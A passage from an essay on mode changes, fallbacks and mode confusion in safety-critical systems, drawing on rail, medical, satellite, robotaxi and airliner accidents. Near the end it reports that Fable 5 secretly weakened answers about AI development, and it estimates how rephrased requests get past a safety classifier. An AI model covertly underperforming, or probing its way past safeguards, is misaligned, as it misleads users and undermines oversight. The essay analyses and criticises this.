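| The magnets are ready, and the screen shows "beam ready" | X-ray | Electron |

Two programs read the mode from different halves of the same variable. One moved the turntable to match the edit, but the other had already loaded the beam settings and did not load them again. The software apparently did not check that the turntable position matched the beam settings.

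The patient was prescribed 180 rads. Later simulations estimated that he received 16,500 to 25,000 rads in less than a second. The beam overwhelmed the dose sensors, so the display showed a large underdose. The operator, who was used to harmless stoppages, pressed the key to continue. The patient died five months later.

The same fault killed a second patient at the clinic that spring. The clinic's physicist and the operator then worked out that the overdose depended on how fast she edited the prescription. The manufacturer's engineer could not reproduce the overdose until the physicist explained this.

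The other race condition caused an overdose in Yakima, Washington, in January 1987. The computer checked the turntable's position only if a certain variable was not zero. The setup routine added 1 to this variable each time it ran, but the variable could hold no number above 255. It therefore returned to zero on every 256th pass, and the computer skipped the check. The operator gave the "set" command when the variable was zero and the turntable was still in the position for aiming with a light. The beam came on at full energy with nothing in place to spread it or convert it to X-rays. The patient may have received 8,000 to 10,000 rads instead of 86.

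Ordinary testing could easily miss this fault. If a command given at a random moment has a 1 in 256 chance of exposing it, a tester would have to give the command about 770 times to have a 95% chance of seeing it. Model checking, which systematically explores the possible orders of events, is better suited to finding race conditions.

The older Therac-20 had the same editing fault but injured nobody, because separate hardware circuits kept the beam off. At the University of Chicago, fuses and breakers tripped as often as three times a week when new students used the Therac-20. The Therac-25 relied on software for many of these protections. The comparison strongly supports Leveson and Turner's argument that fixing individual bugs is not enough to make such a machine safe.

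The manufacturer eventually corrected both faults and added hardware protection, including a separate turntable sensor and a circuit that stops the beam after one excessive pulse. The causes of the other three overdoses remain uncertain.

### The Cambrian line

The Therac-25 mixed old and new settings. On the Cambrian line in Wales, a restart erased safety settings, but a screen kept showing them. *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2019), by Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch, reconstructs what happened.

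The line has no conventional trackside signals. A computer called the radio block center sends each train its permission to move and its maximum speed. On October 19, 2017, seven temporary speed restrictions were in force near level crossings, to give people enough time to see a train coming. The restrictions disappeared that night in five steps:

1. Just after 11 p.m., a train requested a stretch of track that the system had already given to another train. The radio block center restarted itself, as its designers intended in such a conflict.
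2. The restart erased the speed restrictions, which the radio block center held only in temporary memory.
3. A separate server should have sent the restrictions again, but one of its programs had stopped, probably because of a corrupted database.
4. The same program should have updated the signalers' screen. Without an update, the screen showed old data, with all seven restrictions marked in green as loaded.
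5. The server wrongly enabled the button for resuming service. The screen gave the signalers no sign of a problem, and they let trains run again.

The next morning, three drivers crossed the affected section without reporting anything. The fourth drove through a 30 km/h restriction at about 80 km/h and reported the fault. Nobody was hurt, but at 80 km/h someone at a crossing would have had only 4.5 seconds' warning of the train, instead of 12 seconds at 30 km/h.

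The supplier had known that the server alone did not meet the required safety level, so it relied on the signalers to compare the screen with a printed list. But the program that loaded the restrictions also supplied the data for the screen, so one failure defeated both the loading and the check. The written requirements did not explicitly call for separate data paths, and RAIB thinks the programmers probably did not know they were necessary.

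A second server was on standby in case the first failed, but it offered little protection against corrupted data. The active server copied its database to the standby every five seconds, or whenever the data changed, so a corrupted entry could reach both. In laboratory tests, such an entry stopped the program when a server restarted and read the database.

The program may have stopped well before the night of the restart. Trains would still have received the correct limits, because the radio block center had its own copy until it restarted. RAIB could not confirm that the database was corrupt, because staff had deleted the data while restoring service.

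Permanent memory would have prevented the loss. The supplier had added it on a French high-speed line with a similar original design, but considered it unnecessary in Wales because the signalers checked the screen.

After the incident, staff had to enter all restrictions by hand after each restart and run a test train to confirm them. They later replaced this procedure with a second restart and an independent check of the data log. They also checked daily that trains were receiving the restrictions. RAIB asked the supplier for a permanent technical solution. *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (Stewart, 2024), a letter from Britain's rail regulator, lists that recommendation as closed.

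### The Tsuen Wan collision

In Hong Kong, a backup computer lacked safety data because its designers had chosen not to copy the data to it. MTR, the railway operator, was preparing a new signaling system for its Tsuen Wan line. The *Investigation Report on Incident of the New Signalling System Testing* (2019), by EMSD, the government department that investigated the accident, describes three computers. Computer A controlled the trains, B was a hot standby, and C was a warm standby in case both A and B failed.

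The active computer sent data to C every 100 milliseconds. It left out six kinds of data so that whatever had stopped A and B would be less likely to stop C. One of the six was data on conflict zones, such as crossovers, where two trains on different routes could collide. When C took over, it was supposed to rebuild this data from its own stored records and reports from trackside equipment.

According to a paper for the Hong Kong Legislative Council, the contractor found in June 2017 that the software did not follow this design, and changed the software the next month. The change introduced an error that stopped C from running the routine that rebuilt the conflict zones.

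The error caused a collision at 2:44 a.m. on March 18, 2019, during a drill with 34 trains and no passenger service. Staff simulated the failure of A and B, and C took over. C had no conflict zone for the crossover at Central station, so it allowed two trains onto the crossover at once. A train arriving at 19 km/h hit another leaving at 31 km/h, even though the arriving train's driver had pressed the emergency stop button. Both drivers went to the hospital and left the same day.

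The design documents listed some of the data that C would not receive, but did not mention conflict zones. Reviewers therefore had no written requirement to check the rebuilding routine against. The contractor also had not fully simulated conflicting routes after a failure of both A and B. When investigators later ran the same software in a simulator, it again let two trains enter the crossover, so simulating this situation before the drill would probably have revealed the fault.

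The line may not have needed a third computer. Consultants hired by EMSD found that nobody had shown a clear need for C or benefit from it. Felix Schmid, a signaling expert who also advised EMSD, said MTR had requested C to meet strict targets for keeping trains running. But stopping trains is better than running them on a backup without collision protection.

Leaving some of the data uncopied was still a reasonable defense against common-cause failure. The danger arose because C could take control before it had rebuilt the missing data. If C had held all trains until every conflict zone on its stored map was in place, the drill would have ended in a delay.

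The new system entered service in March 2026 with minor problems, such as trains stopping slightly out of position, according to RTHK's *Minor issues, but new signalling system runs well* (2026).

### How to make a changeover safe

A change of mode should be atomic, meaning it takes effect completely or not at all. Software can replace a whole set of values in one step, but a turntable and magnets take seconds to change. The controller therefore has to block any dangerous output until every part has finished.

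One way to do this is to give each set of settings a version number. At Tyler, the X-ray entry would have been version 1 and the electron entry version 2. After the edit, the turntable would have been at version 2 and the beam settings at version 1, and the mismatch would have kept the beam off. The final comparison and the command to start must also be one indivisible step, so that no edit can occur between them. In the Therac-25's software, checking a shared variable and changing it were separate operations.

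The controller also needs confirmation from the equipment, because a record of the command shows only what should have happened. On the Therac-25, the added turntable sensor gave this confirmation. On the Cambrian line, a test train gave it by showing the driver the limits the train had received. The confirmation should reach the people or computers checking it by a separate path, and it must be recent. If the radio block center had numbered its restarts, and the signalers' screen had accepted only data with the latest number, the screen could not have shown the old green markings as current.

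Confirming that a train received data correctly cannot show that the original data was right. If a signaler enters 80 km/h instead of 30, the train can receive that value correctly and still go too fast.

The system should allow no movement or output until the new settings are complete, the equipment matches them and all restrictions are in force. A missing reply must count as a refusal, as it does with the LHC's beam permits. If there are no speed restrictions, the server has to send a message that the number is zero, so that the receiver can tell an empty list from a lost one.

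This rule causes delays, but they may be small. The Cambrian system restarted itself 10 to 12 times a year, so even if each check took an hour, the line would lose at most 12 hours a year.

An aircraft cannot wait for confirmation in the same way, because it needs control commands constantly. If the old controller still works, it can stay in charge until the new one is ready. If it has failed, the new controller has to start with cautious assumptions about any missing data. A railway can also use cautious assumptions to avoid a complete stop. For example, it could limit every train to 30 km/h until the list of restrictions arrives, provided that no restriction is lower than that and the system still keeps the trains apart.

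## Fallbacks that do not fit the situation

A fallback can receive all the data it needs and still cause an accident, because it may be unable to handle the situation in which it takes over. Suppose a car's fallback is to brake, and engineers have shown that the car can stop from 20 m/s within 40 m. If the layer switches to this fallback because the car has lost half its braking force, the car needs 80 m to stop, so the fault that triggered the switch has also reduced the range of situations from which the fallback can recover.

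Engineers therefore have to check a fallback against the equipment that will still work when it takes over. In symbols,

*s* ∈ *R*(*e*) for every (*s*, *e*) in *I*

where *s* is the state of the system, *e* is the set of sensors and actuators that still work, and *R*(*e*) is the recoverable region with that equipment. *I* contains every combination of the two in which the layer may invoke the fallback. The same requirement applies to the less capable models that take over flagged requests in a language-model service, since they have to be safe for exactly the requests that cause a switch.

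A fallback is safe only if it covers every hazard that the previous mode covered. If that mode kept a train from passing red signals and from taking curves too fast, a fallback that only enforces the signals could still let the train take a curve too fast.

Fallbacks also run rarely, so a wrong setting in one can remain a latent failure until the emergency.

### Hitomi

Japan's space agency, JAXA, lost its X-ray satellite Hitomi on March 26, 2016, less than six weeks after launch. The *Hitomi Experience Report* (JAXA, 2016) traces the loss to a safe mode that made the satellite spin faster. JAXA used simulation to reconstruct the last steps of the failure, because they happened after its final contact with the satellite.

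The Hitomi satellite measured its rotation with gyroscopes and corrected their drift with a star tracker, a camera that determines orientation from the stars. After each turn to a new target, the software's estimate of the drift jumped briefly until data from the star tracker brought it down. On March 26, the tracker probably lost its lock on the stars soon after finding them, and the estimate stuck at 21.7° an hour. The software therefore calculated that Hitomi was rotating when it was not. To stop the supposed rotation, it changed the speed of the reaction wheels, which turn a satellite by spinning inside it, and this set Hitomi turning at about 22° an hour. When the star tracker recovered, the software rejected its correct reading because it differed from the software's own estimate by more than one degree.

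A sun sensor could have revealed the error, but the layer did not use it to decide when to enter safe mode. The project team wanted to protect observing time, and the sensor might have caused needless switches because it was accurate over a narrower range of angles than Hitomi needed for normal observations. The layer instead relied on the software's estimate of the Sun's direction, which came from the same faulty calculation.

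The rotation lasted almost six hours and gradually loaded the reaction wheels. When the wheels reached their limit, the layer switched to a safe mode that uses thrusters to stop the rotation and then points the solar panels at the Sun.

The thruster settings were wrong. Hitomi had extended a long boom in late February, which changed the distribution of its mass, so a support company calculated new settings. One software tool produced negative numbers, which the operator had to make positive before entering them into another tool. The operator was doing this job for the first time and did not know about the conversion. The tools had no manual, and nobody checked the result in the simulator. Hitomi received the settings on February 28, and the error went unnoticed for 27 days.

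With these settings, the thrusters sped up the rotation they were meant to stop. JAXA estimates that the boom could withstand rotation of 90° to 125° per second, depending on the axis, and the solar panels about 150° per second. Before the switch, Hitomi had been turning about 15,000 times more slowly than the lowest limit. About half an hour after the switch, the panels and the boom broke off.

The slow rotation needed correcting because the solar panels had turned away from the Sun and were producing less power. But Hitomi had a gentler safe mode that used the reaction wheels. According to JAXA, the layer could have entered that mode first if it had used a wide-angle sun sensor and switched when the Sun was more than 30° off. Switching to the backup computer would then have cleared the false drift estimate, and Hitomi would not have needed its thrusters. At 22° an hour, Hitomi would have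 passed the 30° limit hours before the wheels became overloaded. Because the layer reacted only to overloaded wheels, the thrusters were the only fallback left.

### Santiago de Compostela

A fallback can also work as designed and still leave a hazard uncovered. On July 24, 2013, a passenger train from Madrid derailed at 179 km/h on a curve near Santiago de Compostela, in northwestern Spain, where the limit was 80 km/h. The Railway Accidents Investigation Commission's *Final Report on Serious Railway Accident No 0054/2013* (2014) puts the death toll at 80, one more than the court that later tried the case.

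The line had two protection systems. The newer, the European ERTMS, supervises a train's speed continuously and brakes if the driver does not slow down in time for a lower limit. The older, the Spanish ASFA, receives information only at certain points on the track, mainly at signals. All the signals before the curve were green, so nothing triggered ASFA to brake. It warned the driver only if the train went faster than about 200 km/h.

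ERTMS was unavailable for two separate reasons. On the track, it ended at kilometer 80.069, about 4.2 km before the curve. The original plan had extended it to Santiago station. During construction, however, the project switched to the wider Iberian track gauge, because changing gauge twice within 90 km would have used up much of the time the new line saved. The new tracks could then connect to older ones near the curve, and the station's signaling system, which worked with ASFA, took over that area. A technical standard required the changeover to come before a caution signal located 3.6 km ahead of the curve.

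The train had ERTMS equipment on board, but it was off. Soon after trains of this type started running on the line, the operator, Renfe, had problems with the reliability and availability of their ERTMS equipment. Renfe asked to use ASFA, the line's backup system, instead. Adif, which manages the track, agreed, and these trains then ran on ASFA routinely.

That left only the driver to keep the train from taking the curve too fast. He normally used the caution signal as his cue to start braking. At nearly 200 km/h, a train travels from that signal to the curve in about 65 seconds. The guard phoned him shortly before he reached the signal, and they talked for 100 seconds. He applied the emergency brake only about 200 m before the curve. Even at a steady deceleration of 0.5 m/s², slowing from 200 to 80 km/h takes about 2.6 km.

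Switching from ERTMS to ASFA did lower these trains' maximum speed on Iberian-gauge track from 220 km/h to 200 km/h. The lower limit reduces the general risk of running with less protection, but it barely reduces the risk at a curve with a safe speed of 80 km/h.

The commission named excessive speed as the cause and the phone call as a contributing factor. It also concluded that ending ERTMS before the station had no direct bearing on the accident, because this train would have used ASFA anyway. That is true, but switching on the train's ERTMS equipment would not have been enough either, because the train would still have changed to ASFA before the curve. Speed supervision at the curve required both ERTMS on the track and working equipment on board.

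A simpler remedy was to make the fallback cover the curve. ASFA transmitters on the approach could have made the train brake, but Spanish rules did not require them for permanent speed limits. The commission had investigated six derailments on such curves since 2008, and none of the curves had these transmitters. After the Santiago derailment, it recommended installing them, along with trackside signs, wherever trains must slow sharply.

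The official account may put too much weight on the driver, since the investigating team included the traffic safety directors of both Adif and Renfe. The Spanish investigation commission, CIAF, defended its independence after the European Railway Agency published a report on the investigation (CIAF, 2016). In 2024, a court found both the driver and Adif's former head of operating safety to blame and sentenced each to 30 months in prison (Railvolution, *Verdict reached on Angrois derailment*, 2024).

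### The Cruise robotaxi

On October 2, 2023, a driverless taxi owned by Cruise in San Francisco had a suitable fallback, but its software selected another. A human driver had hit a pedestrian and thrown her into the taxi's path. In a technical review published by Cruise (2024), the engineering firm Exponent found that the taxi hit the woman at 18.6 mph, ran over her and stopped. Less than a tenth of a second later, it began to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.

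After a collision, the software selected a response based on the kind of object, the point of impact and the likely severity. In this case, a frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop, in which the car stays put. But the car's laser sensors detected only the woman's raised leg just before the impact, and the software wrongly located her at the side of the car. The programmed response to a side impact was to stop in the outermost lane. The taxi was already in that lane, but because of a map error, the software did not recognize its position as a valid place to stop.

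Pulling over gets a car out of traffic, but it is dangerous if someone is underneath. A side camera showed the feet and lower legs of the woman under the car throughout, and the software briefly detected the legs but did not identify or track them. The car stopped because one rear wheel was turning at a different rate from the others, which the software treated as a malfunction. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) notes that the car might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet.

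Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that the car should have waited briefly for remote staff before moving. The staff connected within five seconds, but the car was already pulling over by then. Koopman suggests that public criticism of stranded robotaxis may have led designers to favor clearing the road quickly. Exponent also concluded that an attentive human driver would not have driven on without finding out what had happened.

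Cruise later recalled 950 vehicles. The company said in its notice to NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, that the software could make the same mistake after other collisions with a pedestrian low on the ground in front of the car.

### When stopping is safe

The robotaxi industry calls the stopped state at the end of a fallback a "minimal risk condition". As Koopman points out, the term means only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, and the remaining risk need not be minimal. Staying put was clearly the better choice for the Cruise taxi, and the emergency crews who arrived also asked for it to stay where it was. In other situations, stopping can make things worse:

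| Situation | Danger of stopping | Safer fallback |
|---|---|---|
| A car is on a railroad crossing | A train may hit it | Clear the crossing, then stop |
| A train catches fire in a tunnel | Smoke may trap the passengers | Continue to the exit if possible |
| A chemical reactor overheats | The reaction may continue after the pumps stop | Stop the feed but keep the cooling on |
| A satellite's panels face away from the Sun | The battery runs down | Turn slowly toward the Sun |

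Stopping is a good default if the system can stay stopped without further control, in a place where it does not endanger itself or others. Designers can meet these conditions more often by restricting the main controller. For instance, a car that enters a railroad crossing only when there is room on the far side will seldom have to stop on the tracks, though it could still break down there.

Once a car has stopped after a collision, moving it again needs its own justification. Suppose staying in its lane gives the car a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious second crash before help arrives. Pulling over removes that risk but would seriously injure anyone trapped underneath. Assuming the two injuries are equally bad, pulling over is better only if the chance that someone is trapped is below 1 in 1,000. Software may be able to establish this after the car scrapes a parked van, but hardly after it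 hits an unidentified object that could be a person. Waiting a minute for remote staff adds only part of the 1 in 1,000 risk, so Koopman's advice is sound even if stopped cars annoy other drivers.

### One fallback or several

With one fixed fallback, the layer only has to decide when to switch, and engineers can focus their testing on one response. But that response has to be safe in every situation where the layer may use it. For example, a car whose fallback is always to stop where it is will sometimes stop on a railroad crossing.

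A ranked set of fallbacks can cover more situations. Cruise had one for malfunctions, separate from its rules for collisions:

| Level | Condition of the car | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Minor fault that creates no hazard | Finish the shift |
| 2 | Tolerable fault in a safety system | Finish the trip, under stricter limits if needed, then return for repair |
| 3 | Fault that puts its ability to drive at risk | Pull over at the side of the road |
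| 4 | Partial loss of the main driving system | Slow gradually and steer away from high-risk areas such as intersections |
| 5 | Total loss of the main driving system | Stop quickly in the lane |

This ranking keeps a minor fault from stranding a car in traffic, but it is based on how well the car can still drive, which may have little to do with the danger to people around it. Exponent described the car's response when the wheel mismatch interrupted the dragging as an immediate stop. Koopman points out that the car entered a state that calls for gradual slowing and took another three seconds to stop. The quick stop at level 5 would have been better for the woman underneath, even though that level is meant for cars in much worse condition.

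More fallbacks also mean more chances to select the wrong one. Suppose stopping in place is unsafe in 2 of every 100 emergencies, and a second fallback would be safe in both. Adding it reduces accidents only if the layer makes a harmful wrong choice in fewer than 2 of every 100 emergencies. Better sensors can lower that error rate, and so can a stricter rule that allows a fallback only if it is safe in every situation consistent with the sensor readings. For example, if the readings are consistent with a person being either beside the car or under it, this rule excludes pulling over.

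Ordering the fallbacks helps only if the layer switches while the earlier ones still work. The Hitomi satellite had a wheel-based safe mode to try before its thrusters, but that mode was useless once the wheels had reached their limit.

The layer should also check whether a fallback is working. If Hitomi's software had shut off the thrusters when the spin kept rising, the satellite would probably have stayed in one piece, though it would still have needed help from ground controllers. The wheel-speed check on the Cruise taxi served this purpose by luck, since the software had not detected that anyone was trapped.

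The last fallback in the ranking should depend on as little as possible, because it may have to work when much of the system has failed. The Hitomi satellite's last fallback depended on settings that operators had recently changed and never tested in simulation. For the same reason, a robotaxi's last fallback should work without a map.

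## Mode confusion: people who do not know which safeguards are active

Mode confusion occurs when an operator or user is wrong about which mode a system is in. If the system is in mode *m* but the pilot believes it is in mode *b*, the greatest danger comes from relying on safeguards that are in *A*(*b*) but not in *A*(*m*), because they are off. For example, a pilot who believes an Airbus is in normal law may pull the stick all the way back, expecting the computers to prevent a stall, but in alternate law this can cause a stall.

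Confusion often starts when the system changes mode by itself and gives little or no notice. It can also arise when one control does different things in different modes. In normal law on an A330, moving the stick sideways sets how fast the aircraft rolls, but in alternate law 2 it sets the position of the roll surfaces directly. Moving the stick forward or back works much as before, so the pilot suddenly has to control roll and pitch by different rules. A third cause is a display that shows what someone ordered rather than what the system is doing, like the signalers' screen on the Cambrian line, which still marked the erased speed limits as loaded.

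AeroSafety World (2008) quotes Boeing researchers who counted about 25 modes for thrust, direction and height on a typical airliner. They found that some pilots wrongly assumed that every vertical navigation mode took its target altitude from the programmed flight plan.

### Air Inter 148

On January 20, 1992, an Air Inter A320 flew into a mountain at night while approaching Strasbourg. Of the 96 people on board, 87 died. The pilots intended to descend at an angle of 3.3°, but the autopilot took the aircraft down at 3,300 feet per minute, about four times the normal rate.

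FAA's *Airbus A320-111* explains how easily this could happen. Pilots used one knob to set either a descent angle or a descent rate, and a push-button to choose between them. Both values appeared in the same small window:

| Mode | Display in 1992 | Meaning | Height lost in 45 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight path angle | −3.3 | 3.3° downward, or about 800 feet per minute | 600 feet |
| Vertical speed | −33 | 3,300 feet per minute downward | 2,500 feet |

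The aircraft hit the mountain about 45 seconds after it began to descend. A label near the number showed the active mode, but otherwise the two settings differed only by a decimal point.

Investigators never proved that the pilots confused the modes. The Commission of Investigation's *Direct Causes of the Accident* (1993) calls it "quite probable" that they either misunderstood the mode or set the wrong number, and "very improbable" that the control unit failed. Whatever the reason for the steep descent, the crew could also have noticed it from cues such as the vertical speed reading, the nose-down attitude and the increasing speed. But the two pilots communicated little and skipped many of the required callouts. A late change of approach also kept them busy lining up with the runway, and they left the descent entirely to the autopilot.

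The aircraft had no ground proximity warning system, which could have given the crew a last chance to react. Early versions of the system had produced many false warnings in French tests in the 1970s. France therefore did not require it, which helps explain why Air Inter had not yet installed it on its A320s more than 15 years later.

The vertical speed display now shows all four digits, so the same setting reads −3300. In its *Recommendations Relating to the Ergonomics of the Aircraft-Crew Interface* (1993), the commission also asked for the target value to appear on the pilots' main flight display. It criticized the small letter codes that modern cockpits use for modes, because pilots have to look straight at them and work out what they mean. The A320's certification conditions had required some indication of the active mode beyond the position of the mode button. The aircraft had such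 an indication, but a pilot glancing at it could still get the mode wrong.

### Asiana 214

A Boeing 777's automatic throttle can keep the aircraft from flying too slowly, but only in some modes. On July 6, 2013, while approaching San Francisco, the pilots of Asiana flight 214 unintentionally put the throttle in a mode that did not control speed. The aircraft hit a seawall short of the runway, and three of the 307 people on board died.

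The aircraft was too high, and the pilot flying wanted to descend faster. NTSB's *Crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214*, a summary by the US accident investigators, gives the sequence:

1. The pilot selected a mode called "flight level change". The aircraft was below the altitude set in the autopilot, so it began to climb.
2. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle.
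3. This changed the automatic throttle to a mode called HOLD. Despite its name, HOLD does not hold the aircraft's speed.
4. The pilot lowered the nose, and the aircraft descended with its engines at idle. None of the three pilots in the cockpit noticed the change to HOLD.

At 500 feet, the speed was 137 knots, which was right for landing, but it was falling fast. The crew noticed the low speed at about 200 feet but didn't try to climb away until the plane was below 100 feet, which was too late.

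One more mode change could have saved the aircraft. The 777 has two flight directors, which display guidance for the pilots to follow. If both had been off at the same moment, the automatic throttle would have switched to a mode that held 137 knots, according to the NTSB's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall* (2014). Pilots at Asiana had an informal practice of turning both off and then turning one back on. The instructor followed it only loosely, and the two were never off together. The automatic throttle's speed protection therefore depended on the order in which he pressed two switches for a different system.

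The aircraft also had a low-speed alert, but its designers had intended it for cruise, where an aircraft has plenty of height to recover. An alert close to the ground has to come earlier because the engines need time to produce thrust.

Asiana blamed the aircraft's design, arguing that inconsistent automation logic had disabled the minimum speed protection and that the warnings were inadequate (AINonline, 2014). The NTSB named the crew's handling of the approach as the probable cause, but its contributing factors included the complexity of the automation and the poor description of it in Boeing's manuals and Asiana's training. The two views partly overlap. The crew should have abandoned the approach at 500 feet whatever mode the throttle was in, because the engines were at idle and the aircraft was descending at 1,200 feet per minute instead of about 700. But three pilots missed the mode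 change, including an instructor who was an experienced 777 captain, so it was too easy to miss.

The NTSB asked for Boeing's training manual to explain and demonstrate when the automatic throttle does not protect against low speed. Training helps, but pilots still have to remember the exception when they are busiest. The board also saw a need for a simpler design.

### Air France 447

On June 1, 2009, an Air France A330 was cruising at 35,000 feet on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. The captain had gone to rest and left two co-pilots in the cockpit. Ice crystals then probably blocked the Pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed from the pressure of the oncoming air. Less than five minutes later, the aircraft hit the Atlantic, and all 228 people on board died. BEA's *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the French air accident investigators, reconstructs the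 flight from its recorders:

| Time after autopilot disconnected | Aircraft | Information in the cockpit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | The autopilot and automatic thrust disconnect, and alternate law 2 replaces normal law | An alarm sounds, the displayed speed drops from about 275 to 60 knots, and the stall warning sounds briefly twice |
| 11 s | The co-pilot flying is raising the nose, which reaches 11° | The other co-pilot calls out the loss of the speeds and alternate law |
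| 31 s | It is at about 37,000 feet and still climbing | The left speed display is correct again |
| 46 s | It is close to a stall | A continuous stall warning begins and lasts 54 seconds |
| About 1 min 40 s | It is falling at about 10,000 feet per minute, and the captain has just returned | The measured speeds become invalid and the stall warning stops |
| 4 min 23 s | It hits the ocean | |

The rule-switching layer worked as its designers intended. The flight control computers check for blocked probes, and change to alternate law 2 if the airspeed they are using drops by more than 30 knots in one second. But the cockpit displays listed only the consequences, such as the loss of the autopilot and of protections, and did not show that the computers had found the airspeeds unreliable. One message gave a maximum speed but no minimum, which could have suggested that the danger was flying too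 fast.

The blockage usually clears within a minute or two, and until then the crew can fly safely by holding a suitable nose angle and thrust. Both co-pilots realized that they had lost their speed readings, but neither called for the procedure that gives the angle and thrust to use. They had never practiced it at high altitude.

The flight director probably made the situation worse. On the A330 it draws two bars that show the pilot where to point the nose. Before the failure, they guided the pilot to hold the cruise altitude. The bars disappeared when the airspeed readings became unreliable and later came back by themselves, unlike the autopilot, which stays off until a pilot presses a button. They came back in a different mode, with a target climb of first 6,000 and later 1,400 feet per minute. Neither pilot called out the new mode, which appeared only as a small label. BEA considers it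 likely that the bars influenced the co-pilot who kept pulling the nose up, but the recorders cannot show where he was looking.

The stall warning had its own switching rule. If all three measured speeds are below 60 knots, the computers treat the angle-of-attack readings as invalid and the warning stops. The rule prevents false warnings when the airflow is too weak to turn the vanes properly. On this flight, the stall was so deep that the measured speeds fell below 60 knots, and the warning stopped while the stall continued. When the co-pilot lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do, the readings became valid and the warning came back. At least twice he appears to have responded by pulling the nose up again, which silenced it.

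To the crew, silence could mean that the aircraft was not stalled or that the computers had no valid reading. Once the warning has started, a safer rule would keep it on until a valid reading shows that the stall is over or the aircraft is on the ground. But that rule probably would not have saved flight 447. The warning had already sounded for 54 seconds without producing the right response, and BEA thinks it was almost certainly too late to recover by the time the warning stopped.

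### What the pilots of Air France 447 understood

The recordings show that one co-pilot read out the change to alternate law. Neither co-pilot mentioned the stall warning or the shaking that comes with a stall, and nobody identified the stall aloud. BEA concludes that the crew never understood that they were stalling.

Why they did not understand is much less certain, and BEA presents its explanations as possibilities:

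| Possible explanation | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The pilots did not take in the warning | An altitude alert had sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before it |
| They heard it but thought it was false | Crews in similar incidents often did |
| The co-pilot flying thought the aircraft was going too fast | He later said "I have the impression we have speed", reduced thrust to idle and tried to extend the speed brakes |
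| He believed the aircraft could not stall | This is true in normal law, and he may not have absorbed the change |

Only the last of these is strictly mode confusion, and it has the least direct support. The evidence for the third is stronger but mixed, because the co-pilot also set full thrust soon after the continuous warning began, as pilots learned to do near a stall. He may have changed his mind, or been trying to deal with both dangers at once. Flight 447 is therefore good evidence that a change of mode can leave a crew without the information they need, but not proof that the co-pilot was mistaken about which mode was active.

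BEA also compared the crew with those in 17 other incidents in similar conditions. Those crews also rarely used the unreliable-airspeed procedure, and many found the stall warning surprising or inconsistent, so it is hard to blame the confusion on two unusually weak pilots. But confusion alone did not cause the crash, since the other crews generally stayed close to their original flight path until the airspeed readings returned. On flight 447, the co-pilot responded to a brief loss of airspeed data with strong and persistent nose-up commands, which stalled the aircraft.

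### Where pilots look

Cockpit designers usually announce a mode change with a few letters at the top of the main flight display. A team from Boeing, NASA and the University of Illinois tested how well this works. Twenty experienced Boeing 747-400 pilots each flew a one-hour scenario in a full simulator that included several events designed to challenge their understanding of the automation. The team tracked the pilots' eyes, recorded their actions and examined their knowledge of the system.

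In one eye-tracking experiment, pilots looked at basic readings such as speed and altitude far more than at the mode display. They often failed to check that a mode they had selected was active, or to notice when the automation changed mode by itself. Sometimes they looked at the letters on the mode display but did not work out what the new mode would make the aircraft do. In another eye-tracking experiment, crews used various methods to keep track of the autopilot and relied little on the mode display.

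A simulator session full of difficult events cannot show how often pilots miss a mode change on ordinary flights. But the result fits Asiana 214, where three pilots missed the word HOLD, and it suggests that a label is a weak way to announce the loss of a safeguard. Pilots already watch the speed, so the speed display would be a better place to warn them that nothing is controlling the speed.

Adding more alarms is a poor solution to mode confusion. On Air France 447, the messages changed so quickly that reading them drew the second co-pilot's attention away from the flight path. BEA cites research showing that people who are busy with a visual task can miss a sound that conflicts with what they see. BEA suggests backing up the stall warning with a visual signal, because the stall marker on the speed display disappears when the computers reject the airspeeds.

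### Fable 5's hidden safeguard

In the aircraft accidents, the cockpit displayed the change of mode, though poorly. Anthropic deliberately hid a change of mode when it released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. Users saw a notice if a biology or hacking request went to a weaker model. If they asked about developing frontier language models, Fable 5 still answered under its own name, but Anthropic used what it called "interventions to limit Claude's effectiveness" and did not tell users when these were active.

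Goldman reports that Anthropic disclosed this policy in one paragraph of the model's 319-page system card. A careful reader could know that the safeguard existed, but not whether it had weakened a particular answer.

Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, quotes Anthropic's reasons for using a hidden safeguard. According to the company, people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. A hidden one can cover a narrower set of requests, which let Anthropic release the model quickly with very few false positives.

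Hiding a safeguard makes it harder to probe. Suppose a classifier misses 2% of rephrased requests and someone tries 50 versions. If the misses are independent, there is about a 64% chance that at least one version gets through. That person can immediately see which one if the safeguard is visible, but has to judge the quality of 50 answers if it is hidden. A well-equipped AI company can do that by running the suggested code or comparing the answers with another model's, so hiding the safeguard only slows it down.

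Ordinary users have fewer ways to find out which safeguards are active. A researcher who gets a poor answer cannot tell whether the problem is hard, the question was unclear or the safeguard was on, and may spend days building on bad advice. When the safeguard is hidden, users cannot see or report its false alarms, so Anthropic loses a way to find them, and outsiders cannot check that they are rare.

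Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, but the effect on a small group could be much larger. If 0.1% of requests concerned AI development, for example, and all the affected requests were among them, the safeguard would weaken 30% of the answers to those requests.

Researchers objected within hours, but not all for the same reason. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, was appalled at losing access underhandedly. Dean Ball, a former White House technology adviser, wrote that the policy strengthened the case that AI safety was a pretext for monopolistic behavior. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected to the restriction itself, because Anthropic could use its best model for AI research while hindering everyone else. Making the safeguard visible addresses Lambert's complaint but not Howard's. Willison, a software developer, welcomed the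 visibility but still wanted Anthropic to drop this category of restrictions altogether.

Anthropic apologized the day after launch and said it had made "the wrong tradeoff". It announced that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8 from that week and that the API would return a reason for each refusal. It also warned that users might see more false positives while it improved the classifiers.

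The reversal was right. Hiding a safeguard is easiest to justify when even one successful probe could be catastrophic. But Anthropic had made its biology and hacking safeguards visible from the start, and it is hard to see why AI development needed more secrecy than biological weapons. A notice of the fallback can also give the general reason for the switch without identifying the words that triggered it.

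### Unannounced rerouting in Codex

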